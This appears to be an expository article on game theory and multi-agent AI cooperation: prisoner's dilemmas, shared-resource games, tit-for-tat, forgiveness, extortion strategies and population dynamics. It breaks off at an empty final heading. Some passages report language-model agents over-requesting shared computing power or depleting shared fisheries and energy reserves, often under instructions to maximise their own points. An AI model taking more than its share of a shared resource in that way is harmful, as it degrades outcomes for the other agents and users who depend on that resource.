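# Unconditional and conditional cooperation among AI agents, and what each does to collective outcomes

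## Social dilemmas and the two kinds of cooperation

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. AI agents can face one whenever they share a limited resource. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets up a small case in which five agents, one each for images, text, video, code and voice, share a server that offers 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 units and does its own job better the more it gets. If the requests total 20 or less, every agent receives what it asked for. Otherwise, the server multiplies each request by (20 / total)², so every agent gets less than it asked for, and the shortfall grows quickly as the total rises above 20.

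Five requests of 4 just fit, and each agent gets 4. Five requests of 8 add up to 40, the multiplier drops to a quarter, and each agent gets 2. All five agents would therefore get twice as much if they halved their requests from 8 to 4. But under this rule, an agent always gets more by requesting more, whatever the others request. When the other four ask for 4, an agent that asks for 8 gets about 5.6 and cuts the others to about 2.8 each. When the other four ask for 8, an agent that asks for 4 gets only 1.2, compared with 2 if it also asks for 8.

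Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first put the agent's own task first, the second put the shared limit first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The agents over-asked under all three, though less under the second and third. The sizes of these differences are rough because the experiment had three repetitions of five rounds each. The incentive to over-ask follows from the throttling rule, so we don't need an experiment to establish it.

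*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a language model plus software that turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back to it and repeats. To have an agent play a game, researchers send the model a prompt with the rules and the history so far, and a program reads the move from its reply.

What the result means depends a good deal on the goal in that prompt. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the prompt tells the model to run one client's computing jobs and finish as many as possible before their deadlines. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, instructed every model to maximise its own points. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) left the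 player's goal out of its basic prompt, though the prompt did say that the group "must" reach its target. A model that takes as much as it can after being told to maximise its own points is following instructions, so the finding differs from one where a model does so without being told to.

### Cooperating always, or only on a condition

On the shared server, an agent cooperates by asking for 4 and defects by asking for 8. Defecting means taking the action that benefits oneself but harms the group. An agent that asks for 8 while the others ask for 4 is free-riding, because it benefits from their cooperation without cooperating itself.

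An unconditional cooperator asks for 4 regardless of what the others have done or what it expects them to do. A conditional cooperator asks for 4 only if the others meet some condition, which may concern their past behaviour, reputation, commitments or the rule they use to decide. As long as everyone cooperates, the two policies produce the same requests, so someone watching the server can't tell which one an agent follows until somebody defects. Huynh and colleagues similarly note that in self-play, a test where every player is a copy of the same model, smooth cooperation may come from agents that respond to one another or from agents that follow a fixed habit.

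Unilateral restraint is holding back from a profitable but risky or harmful action without waiting for others to do the same. An agent can do this at a given moment without adopting unconditional cooperation, which is a policy for every moment. For example, a conditional cooperator can hold back first, see whether anyone follows, and stop holding back if nobody does.

Reid and colleagues argue that only enforced rules will remedy the overuse of resources, because an organisation whose agents respect a shared limit will soon lose out to organisations whose agents don't. They base this on incentives and did not measure it. The server arithmetic supports part of their argument. When one of the five agents asks for 4 units and the others ask for 8, the first agent's share drops from 2 units to 1.2, while each of the others rises from 2 to about 2.5. However, the group's total also rises, from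 10 units to 11.1.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players with two choices each. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker later named it after a story he added about two prisoners. Tewolde and colleagues use the following payoffs, with player A's points first in each cell and player B's second.

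| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers work as if each player starts with 1 point, and a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2.

A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is A's best response in both cases, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. The same is true for B, so two players who meet once and care only about their own points end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

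Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in single rounds of this game and three other dilemmas. The newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. All six had instructions to maximise their own points, so the results mostly show that the newer models can identify a dominant action and take it.

The players' combined payoff is 2 if both defect, 3 if only one cooperates, and 4 if both cooperate. Each act of cooperation adds one point to the total even when the partner defects, so refusing to help a defector lowers the total from 3 to 2. Someone who cares about the total and considers only one round should therefore want every player to cooperate unconditionally.

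If the total is what counts, the case against one-sided cooperation therefore depends on how it affects later behaviour. A partner who collects 3 points every round has no reason to change. Other agents may see that defecting earns more and copy it, or users may switch from the model that earns 0 to the one that earns 3.

When a conditional cooperator refuses to cooperate with a defecting partner, it lowers the pair's total for that round from 3 points to 2 to try to raise the total in later rounds. If one refusal leads the partner to cooperate from then on, each later round yields 4 points instead of 3, so the pair recovers the loss after a single round. If the partner never changes, the pair loses a point every round with no later gain. Which policy is better for the group therefore depends on how partners respond, which the payoff table doesn't show.

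### Three games for larger groups

In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by some factor and split equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. In Tewolde and colleagues' three-player version, each player has 1 point to keep or contribute, and the pot grows by half, so each contribution gives every player, including the contributor, half a point. Everyone ends up with 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if all do. A lone contributor ends up with 0.5 while the other two have 1.5 each. Defection is dominant here too, and each contribution again raises the group's total by half a point, whatever the others do.

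In the shared-resource game, agents harvest something that grows back, such as fish or pasture. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used version called GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Whatever they leave in the water doubles by the end of the month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month, and each agent catches 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and there is nothing more to catch. One agent overfishing is enough to deplete the lake. If four agents take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 20, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 80 to 40, and in the third month there is less than the 60 tons they want to take.

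Overuse in this game can have a cause other than free-riding, because a user who empties the lake also loses its own future catch. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model draw on a shared energy reserve, each with the goal of maintaining its own electricity supply. The groups preserved the reserve when demand stayed within its maximum refill rate and overdrew it when demand was higher. The researchers calculated that, under the same conditions, purely self-interested users who valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's would have sustained the reserve. The models' overuse therefore looks more like impatience than shrewd selfishness, and a remedy aimed at free-riders might not prevent it.

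In the collective-risk game, players try to reach a target by contributing to a shared pool. In Huynh and colleagues' version, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability p that they all lose what they have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

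Defection is no longer dominant here. If p = 0.9 and the other five players pay 20 each, a player who also pays 20 keeps 20 for certain. A player who pays nothing makes the group miss the target and has a one in ten chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average, so the best response is to pay. But if the other five pay nothing, no single player can reach the target, and the best response is to pay nothing as well. Both patterns are self-sustaining. When p is below one half, the group does best if nobody pays, since reaching the target costs more than the expected loss. Within any one group, whoever pays less earns more on average (unless loss is certain and the target is missed), so each player would still prefer that somebody else supply the last few units.

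The earlier point about the total does not always hold in the collective-risk game. With p = 0.9 and nobody paying, the six players can expect a total of 24 units. If one player pays in 20 and the rest pay nothing, the group still falls far short of the target, and the expected total drops to 22 because the 20 units are lost. One-sided cooperation helps the group when each contribution does some good by itself, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but a lone cooperator may waste its money when contributions do good only once there are enough of them.

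### What cooperation can depend on

A conditional cooperator needs some evidence about its partner. There are four main kinds.

- The partner's past actions. Conditional cooperation on this basis is reciprocity, help for help and refusal for refusal, and its best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. It requires that the same players meet again and that they do not know which round will be the last.
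- The partner's reputation, meaning how it has treated others. This works between strangers, but Reid and colleagues point out that it needs lasting identities, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can come back under a new name.
- Binding commitments. The partner may have signed a contract that makes defection expensive. Or both players may hand their moves to a mediator, whose published plan is to cooperate only if both have done so.
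- The partner's decision rule. An agent that can read the program its partner runs can cooperate with just those programs that would cooperate in return. The two need no shared past and no future.

### Measuring how the group does

The collective outcome is the result for the whole group, which researchers measure by the total payoff, by whether the group met a shared target, or by the harm it avoided. A group can do well on one measure and badly on another, and Piatti and colleagues warn that no single number describes the whole state of a game like theirs. They report how long the resource lasted, how much each agent gained, how close the group came to the best possible harvest, how equally it shared, and how often agents took more than the sustainable amount. Groups of Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, scored 91 out of 100 on equality but emptied the resource in the first month every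 time.

The survival rate depends on how survival is defined. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the GovSim fishery with eight newer models and added a rule that agents who catch too little for too long drop out for good. In the runs where fish were plentiful and agents could not make laws, 52.5% of groups lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, while 72.5% had at least one member left at the end.

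The total doesn't show how payoffs are divided between players, which matters a lot for unconditional cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is what players get when all defect and 1 is what they get when all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair with one cooperator and one defector averages 0.5 on this scale, but the defector scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1, so the cooperator is worse off than if both had defected.

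Their single-round tests showed a similar result. Averaged over all pairings and all four games, the six models scored 0.07, slightly better than universal defection. Five scored between 0.09 and 0.14, while GPT-4o, which did much of the cooperating, scored −0.13.

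## Reciprocity between two players

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, the continuation probability. The average game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so a game with δ = 0.8 lasts five rounds on average. The same calculations apply to an endless game in which players value each round's points at 80% of the previous round's. As before, players get 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0.

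### When cooperating pays

Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying A's previous move. If A always cooperates, it earns 2 points a round for an average of five rounds, or 10. If A always defects, it earns 3 points once and then 1 point a round for the remaining four, or 7. If A alternates, defecting first and then cooperating so that B cooperates again, it earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth 3/(1 − δ²), or about 8.3. A therefore does best by cooperating. If B cooperates unconditionally, however, A can earn 3 points in every round, or 15, by always defecting.

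| What A does (δ = 0.8) | Points for A and B if B plays tit-for-tat | Points for A and B if B always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Alternates, defecting first | 8.3 and 6.7 | 12.8 and 4.4 |
| Always defects | 7 and 4 | 15 and 0 |

As before, the better policy for the pair depends on how the partner responds. If A always defects, B's retaliation lowers the pair's total from 15 points to 11. If A picks whatever earns it the most, retaliation raises the total from 15 to 20. When B tests a constant defector with tit-for-tat, B gets 4 points, only one fewer than if it had also defected from the start.

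When A cooperates, A loses 1 point and B gains 2. If B plays tit-for-tat, B gives A 2 points in return in the next round. That round happens with probability δ, so A can expect 2δ points back. Cooperating is worthwhile for A if 2δ is at least 1, so the threshold for δ is 1/2.

For other payoffs, game theorists write T for the lone defector's payoff, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator's payoff. Cooperating does at least as well as constant defection if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), and at least as well as alternation if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). δ has to reach the larger of these fractions, though here both are 1/2. More elaborate plans don't need checking. Tit-for-tat depends only on A's last move, so A is always in one of two situations, with B about to cooperate or B about to defect. A can do no better than to make the same choice each time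 a situation comes up, and any plan that does so amounts to one of the three in the table.

Under grim trigger, a harsher condition, a player cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. The partner cannot restore cooperation after that, so alternation is no longer an option and only the first fraction matters.

Reciprocity doesn't work if both players know which round is the last. Neither can reward or punish a move made in that round, so both defect. Moves in the second-to-last round then can't influence the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

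### The folk theorem

When δ is at least 1/2, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each one's strategy is a best response to the other's. There are many other equilibria. By the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, any pair of average payoffs possible in the game can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the mutual-defection payoff.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ. If B always defects, A loses a point each time it cooperates, and B's behavior doesn't change. Unequal arrangements can be stable too. Suppose A cooperates in every round while B defects in every third round, and any departure from this pattern makes both defect forever. A averages 1.33 points a round and B averages 2.33. A would prefer equal treatment, but if δ is about 0.83 or more, A still does better by keeping to the pattern than by breaking it.

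A long enough relationship makes cooperation possible but not certain, and a player who meets a stranger can't tell from the payoffs alone which equilibrium the stranger has in mind.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) held a computer tournament to find practical advice on this problem. He recruited entrants, mainly game theorists, who each submitted a program to play the repeated game. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average score over all their matches. The winner was tit-for-tat, the shortest program, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

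Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 strategies, and tit-for-tat won again, even though entrants knew the results of the first. Both tournaments used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which put the threshold for tit-for-tat at 2/3. The rules of the second tournament gave each move a 0.346% chance of being the last, so δ was about 0.997, well above the threshold.

*The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod's later account of the tournaments, identifies four properties that tend to make a strategy succeed. The strategy is never the first to defect, it retaliates when the other player defects, it forgives once the other player cooperates again, and it is easy for the other player to read. Tit-for-tat has all four. It can't outscore its partner in any match, because it defects only in reply to a defection and so never exploits its partner more often than its partner exploits it.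 It would have ranked near the bottom if the tournaments had counted matches won, but it won on total score because it and many different partners did well together.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving Fortran code of all 63 entries and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Most of the rest went to Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation and checks every 25 moves whether its opponent looks random or mostly hostile. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so Borufsen's more complicated program could have won it by chance. The researchers also corrected a bug in the original runner-up's code, and that entry fell to twelfth place.

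Tit-for-tat's success depended more on the other entrants than on luck. All of the top 15 strategies cooperated in at least 80% of their moves, so tit-for-tat had plenty of cooperation to return. Knight and colleagues found that this field especially favoured tit-for-tat, and that it is hard to beat as long as the original entries make up most of the field. They then ran a far larger tournament with every strategy they could get. According to a blog post about the work, *A new preprint* (2025), tit-for-tat did not win, and the best of the 1980 entries came 16th. Almost all of the top 15 were produced by reinforcement learning and had learned to behave differently in different situations.

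Even the right amount of forgiveness depended on which other programs entered. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. When it was entered in the second, it did much worse than tit-for-tat because other programs exploited its leniency. There are reasons to retaliate, forgive and not defect first that don't depend on Axelrod's entrants, but the tournaments are weak evidence for tit-for-tat's exact rule of answering each defection with one defection.

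### Slips

That recipe has a serious flaw when players make mistakes. Suppose A defects by accident, or B misreads A's move as a defection. In the next round, B defects in response while A copies B's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, so each alternates between getting 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 per round.

A second slip ends the alternation. It's equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to cause mutual defection, which lasts until another slip restarts the alternation. Over a long game, the players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. They average 1.5 points a round instead of 2, the same as two players who toss coins. Making slips rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because alternation and mutual defection then last longer too. But it postpones the first breakdown, which comes after about 50 rounds if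 each player slips in 1% of its moves. Grim trigger does even worse, since one slip ends cooperation for good and the average falls towards 1.

Generous tit-for-tat deals with this by forgiving some defections. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it answers a defection with cooperation with probability q. More forgiveness repairs slips faster but also makes deliberate defection cheaper. When A cooperates instead of defecting, B's chance of cooperating in the next round goes up from q to 1. A can therefore expect 2δ(1 − q) points back for the 1 point it pays. Cooperation remains A's best response as long as

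q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

In a game that never ends (δ = 1), the limit on forgiveness is 1/2. It falls to 0.375 when δ = 0.8 and to 0 when δ = 1/2, which allows no forgiveness. For other payoffs, the limit in an endless game is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs, it is 1/3.

The next table gives long-run average points per round for different values of q. In the first column of points, both players use the strategy and slip in 1% of their moves. In the other two columns, neither player slips.

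| Chance of forgiving (q) | Each player, when both use the strategy | A constant defector facing it | The strategy's user facing that defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 1.97 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 (always cooperates) | 1.99 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the points that tit-for-tat loses to accidental defections. Forgiving one in two adds only another 0.06 points when both players mean to cooperate, but it raises a constant defector's average from 1.2 to 2, which is as much as a cooperative partner gets.

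Win-stay, lose-shift repairs slips without random forgiveness. A player using it repeats its last move if that move earned 2 or 3 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. If both players use it and A defects by accident, A earns 3 points and keeps defecting, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the slip. If each move has a 1% chance of being a slip, the two players average about 1.97 points per round.

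However, the strategy protects less well against deliberate defectors. It cooperates every other round against a constant defector, who gets 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.8, the defector earns about 10.6 points in total, more than the 10 that a cooperative partner would earn. To be stable, win-stay, lose-shift needs cooperation to be more productive. If cooperating took 1 point from the player and gave the partner 3 instead of 2, the strategy would be stable for δ of at least 1/2. It also exploits unconditional cooperators. If a player using it defects against one by accident, the player gets 3 points and keeps defecting until another slip.

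### What one player can enforce alone

A conditional policy sets the terms on which the other player earns points, and those terms need not be fair. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied long games between players who remember only the previous round. Each player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. They proved that some sets of these probabilities force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, no matter how the other player behaves. They called these strategies zero-determinant, after a determinant that becomes zero in the proof. The other player can't escape this relation by remembering more rounds, because against an opponent with a short memory, every long-memory strategy has the same effect as some short-memory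 one.

The payoffs used here allow a simpler derivation. A player's average score is 1, minus its own rate of cooperation, plus twice its partner's rate. Suppose X cooperates with probability p after Y cooperates, and with probability q after Y defects. Each time Y cooperates, it loses 1 point in that round and gains 2(p − q) points on average in the next, so X sets Y's return on cooperation by choosing p and q.

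If p − q is exactly 1/2, Y gets back exactly the points it gives up by cooperating, and its average score is 1 + 2q whatever it does. X can therefore hold Y's score at any level between 1 and 2 by its choice of q. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/2 holds Y's score at 2, so Y no longer has any reason to cooperate, which is why 1/2 is the limit on forgiveness. X can't set its own score, which always rises with Y's rate of cooperation, and Press and Dyson proved that no player can do so in the prisoner's dilemma in general.

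X can also use the rate of return for extortion. If p = 0.8 and q = 0, X plays tit-for-tat but fails to return one in five acts of cooperation. Y still gets back 1.6 points for every point it gives up by cooperating, so it earns most by always cooperating. Y then averages 1.6 points and X 2.2. However much Y cooperates, X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is exactly twice Y's.

Extortion works on partners that adjust their play to raise their own score without considering what the extortioner is trying to do. Press and Dyson simulated such a partner with Axelrod's payoffs, against an extortioner that claimed five times its partner's gain over mutual defection. In each of ten runs, which differed in how easily the partner could change each part of its strategy, the partner made small improvements until it cooperated fully. It ended up with 1.59 points a round and the extortioner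 with 3.94, where mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

Under the payoffs used here, an extortioner has less to gain. If X takes twice Y's gain, X scores 2.2 points instead of 2. To take a larger share, X must return less of Y's cooperation, which shrinks Y's reward for cooperating towards zero. If X returned only half, it would score 2.5, but Y would have nothing to gain by cooperating, so X's score must stay below 2.5.

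Y may also adapt in order to change X's behaviour. If Y refuses to cooperate, it loses 0.6 points a round, but X loses 1.2. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusal makes sense if X might settle for less, but achieves nothing if X's strategy is fixed. *Outlearning extortioners* argues for "unbending" strategies, which can lead an extortioner that is also learning to become fairer.

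Conditional partners resist extortion automatically. When the extortioner with p = 0.8 meets a tit-for-tat player, the tit-for-tat player copies each defection until cooperation dies out and both earn 1 point a round. Two extortioners also end up with 1 each, and *The Art of War* stresses that how a strategy does against itself becomes crucial once strategies compete in a population. Against generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, the extortioner averages about 1.86 points to its partner's 1.43, but it would have earned 2 by cooperating.

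Experiments with people have given mixed results on whether extortion or generosity scores higher. In early ones, participants didn't know their opponent was a program. An extortionate program outscored each person it played, but a generous program scored more on average because people cooperated with it more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite for long games in which people knew they were playing a computer. People eventually cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, and more than half of the extortionate players scored more than they would have from mutual cooperation. In the early experiments, people seem to have been protected by their resentment, which a player that cares only about its own points wouldn't feel.

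### Partners and rivals

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes two classes, partners and rivals, that include most of the well-known strategies. A partner strategy achieves mutual cooperation with its own kind and never lets the other player earn more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. A rival strategy never lets the other player earn more than it does. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and generous tit-for-tat with q below its limit are partners when δ is high enough. Constant defection and extortion are rivals. Unconditional cooperation is neither, because a defector can take 3 points a round from it.

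In a game that will end at some point, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner must be willing to cooperate first, which a rival must not do because it would fall behind if the other player did not reciprocate. Two rivals therefore never start cooperating, and they earn 1 point each.

Against a partner strategy, even an entirely selfish player can't do better than by cooperating fully. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) worked out which strategies that respond to the other player's last several moves have this property. They found that these strategies sustain cooperation even against an opponent with a longer memory. A developer that wants its agent to cooperate without inviting exploitation therefore doesn't need to give it the longest memory or foresee every strategy it might meet.

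In a game with no end, the first round no longer matters, and a strategy can be both a partner and a rival. Tit-for-tat is both as long as neither player makes a mistake. Murase and Baek found others through an exhaustive search, including one they call CAPRI, short for cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. Under its second rule, a player that defects by accident accepts one round of retaliation and keeps cooperating.

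### How much to forgive

A player that knows it defected by accident can restore cooperation without anyone forgiving a deliberate defection. If A defects by accident and then cooperates while B retaliates, B returns to cooperation in the following round, and B needs only ordinary tit-for-tat to do so. This doesn't work when B mistakes A's cooperation for defection, because A has nothing to make up for. One of them then has to leave a defection unpunished.

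How often to forgive depends first on how common slips are. If q, the chance of forgiving a defection, is ten times the slip rate, two generous players lose less than a tenth of what they gain from cooperating. At a slip rate of 1%, that is one defection in ten. At a slip rate of 5%, the pair averages 1.74 if both players forgive one defection in ten and 1.88 if they forgive one in three. Frequent slips also lower the limit on forgiveness, from 0.5 to about 0.44 in an endless game with 5% slips, because they make the reward for cooperating less reliable.

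*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) found that players in several relationships at once may need to be more forgiving when what happens in one game affects how they play in another. If a player responds to one partner's defection by defecting against a different partner, the second partner sees a defection for no reason.

The expected length of the relationship sets the upper limit on forgiveness. With δ = 0.8 and 1% slips, a player that forgives more than 37.5% of defections gives its partner a reason to defect. Plain tit-for-tat loses little in this case, because fewer than one game in ten contains a slip. In a relationship of hundreds of rounds, slips are almost certain and tit-for-tat loses more, but the limit rises to nearly one half. An agent can then forgive 10% to 30% of defections and still leave its partner better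 off cooperating.

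## What unconditional cooperators do to a population

An agent's policy affects the wider population as well as the partners it meets. Agents or their users copy what works, so successful policies become more common. This selection includes users switching from one model to another. Unconditional cooperation can harm a group indirectly if it changes which other policies succeed.

The simplest model of selection, replicator dynamics, describes a very large population whose members meet at random. In this model, a policy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff.

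### How defectors get in

In a population of reciprocators, who play tit-for-tat, and unconditional cooperators, every pair cooperates throughout. With the payoffs used so far and δ = 0.8, everyone earns 10 points a game. Because both types earn the same, selection favors neither, and the share of unconditional cooperators can rise by chance without anyone noticing.

Now a single defector arrives. It earns 7 points from a reciprocator and 15 from an unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators make up a fraction u of the population, the defector earns on average

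7(1 − u) + 15u = 7 + 8u.

The defector earns more than the 10 points everyone else earns if u, the share of the population that cooperates unconditionally, is above 3/8. If u is 30%, the defector earns 9.4 points and its policy dies out, but if u is 50%, it earns 11 and its policy spreads.

For other values of δ the limit is 1 − 1/(2δ), which never exceeds one half, however long relationships last. Forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat has the same limit, because a defector earns the same whether 3/8 of its partners never retaliate or all of them forgive with probability 3/8.

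Game theorists call an agent a second-order free-rider if it cooperates but leaves the punishing of defectors to others. Unconditional cooperators fit this description, because the reciprocators' readiness to retaliate protects them too. In many games, punishing a defector reduces the punisher's own payoff, for example through a fee for imposing a fine. Cooperators who don't punish then earn more than those who do, so selection removes the punishers. Tit-for-tat gives up less, because it punishes by withholding help. Against a defector, a reciprocator earns 4 points and an unconditional cooperator earns 0, so in this game unconditional cooperators do as well as reciprocators only when there are no defectors.

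Accidental moves give unconditional cooperators an advantage over tit-for-tat players. In very long games where 1% of each player's moves are accidental, two tit-for-tat players average 1.5 points a round because they retaliate against each other's accidents. An unconditional cooperator paired with a tit-for-tat player averages 1.97. Selection then favours unconditional cooperators until they make up nearly the whole population, well past the share at which defectors can invade. If the reciprocators forgive one defection in ten, the unconditional cooperator's advantage over them shrinks from 0.47 points a round to about 0.06.

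### Outbreaks and recoveries

Once defectors spread, unconditional cooperators decline fastest because they earn nothing from a defector. As these cooperators disappear, defectors are left to play against reciprocators, earning 7 points, and each other, earning 5.

For these payoffs, the replicator equations have an exact solution. While any defectors are present, the reciprocators' share grows if it is above one quarter and shrinks if it is below. The next table shows what happens when a few defectors enter a population of reciprocators and unconditional cooperators.

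| Unconditional cooperators at the start | Defectors at their peak | Unconditional cooperators at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | They never spread | 30% |
| 50% | 8% | 23% |
| 60% | 27% | 10% |
| 70% | 57% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 100% | None |

In the middle three rows, the defectors replace the unconditional cooperators, then earn less than the reciprocators and die out. Everyone cooperates again, and the share of unconditional cooperators can drift back up until the next outbreak of defection. In the last row, reciprocators start as less than a quarter of the population, so they die out too, and everyone ends up earning 5 points a game instead of 10.

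Helping a defector in every round raises the total score of that match from 11 points to 15, but it indirectly lowers the population's scores by making defection profitable enough to spread.

Universal defection is easier to escape when relationships last longer. Reciprocators outearn defectors once their share of the population exceeds (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is one quarter when δ = 0.8, as before, but only about 1% when δ = 0.99. In a small population, or one where reciprocators mostly meet each other, that many could arise by chance.

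### Cooperators that never change

So far, any agent could switch to a policy with a higher payoff. But a developer can fix an AI agent's policy so that it always cooperates, whatever its payoff. Researchers use the term "zealots" for players whose policy never changes, and a few cooperating zealots can keep cooperation from dying out.

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models people who play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each other and with AI agents. Samaritan AIs help everyone. Discriminatory AIs help only those who cooperate, and the model assumes that these AIs always know in advance what their partner will do.

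From time to time, a person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen person or AI and copies the other's move with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the other's payoff minus the person's own. The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss, while at β = 5 a person copies someone who earns one point more 99% of the time. Booker and colleagues describe a low β as a slow-moving society and a high β as a fast-moving one, although β sets how closely people follow payoffs and not how often they reconsider.

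Suppose again that a cooperator gives up 1 point to give its partner 2. Samaritan AIs don't change the incentive to defect, because defectors benefit from them as much as cooperators do. They can still increase cooperation because some people who meet a Samaritan copy it, even though it earns less. Discriminatory AIs do change the incentive. If they make up a fraction α of the population, cooperating brings an extra 2α points on average. When α is above one half, this is more than the 1 point the cooperator gives up.

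In a very large population, the researchers' equations imply that Samaritans bring everyone to cooperate if their share is at least 1 − e^(−β).

| Intensity of selection (β) | Samaritan AIs needed for full cooperation | Discriminatory AIs needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

A few Samaritans are enough when people pay little attention to payoffs, but when people follow payoffs closely, hardly anyone copies an agent that earns less, and Discriminatory AIs do better. For these payoffs, the switch happens at a β of about 0.7. The published version of the study, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro and colleagues, 2024), reaches the same overall conclusion. A related model of a fairness game, *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), also found that Samaritans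 became ineffective under strong selection, while Discriminatory AIs led both the people making offers and those receiving them to full fairness.

However, Discriminatory AIs have to make up a large share of the population to sustain cooperation. If AIs are 40% of the population and β = 1, Samaritans keep about 39% of people cooperating, while Discriminatory AIs leave nobody cooperating in the long run, because people still do better by defecting. If cooperating gave the partner 4 points instead of 2, Discriminatory AIs would need to be only a quarter of the population.

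Zimmaro and colleagues also found more cooperation when people can tell AIs from humans and ignore how much the AIs earn. In the equations, with β = 5 and 40% Samaritans, this raises the share of people who cooperate from under 1% to about 34%, because the Samaritans' low earnings no longer deter people from copying them.

The model assumes that people copy a single move rather than a rule, which counts against Discriminatory AIs. A defector who meets one sees only defection, so has no cooperation to copy. If people could copy the rule of helping those who help, Discriminatory AIs would also teach by example.

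When agents in the repeated game with δ = 0.8 can copy tit-for-tat as a whole policy, fixed reciprocators support cooperation better than fixed unconditional cooperators do under the replicator equations. Suppose 10% of the population always cooperates and never switches strategy, while everyone else chooses between tit-for-tat and constant defection. Reciprocators must then make up 35% of the population to outearn defectors, up from 25% without the fixed cooperators, because defectors can exploit the fixed cooperators in every round. Fixed reciprocators count towards the 25%, and once they exceed it on their own, everyone else does better by reciprocating too.

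Language models can also spread cooperation by talking. In Hsing, Zheng and colleagues' *You Only Align Once* (2026), one agent trained to cooperate passed cooperative behaviour on to untrained agents through conversation alone, in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This influence doesn't depend on the cooperator earning more, so payoff-based models may underestimate what a single committed agent can do.

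### Selection among strategies that language models write

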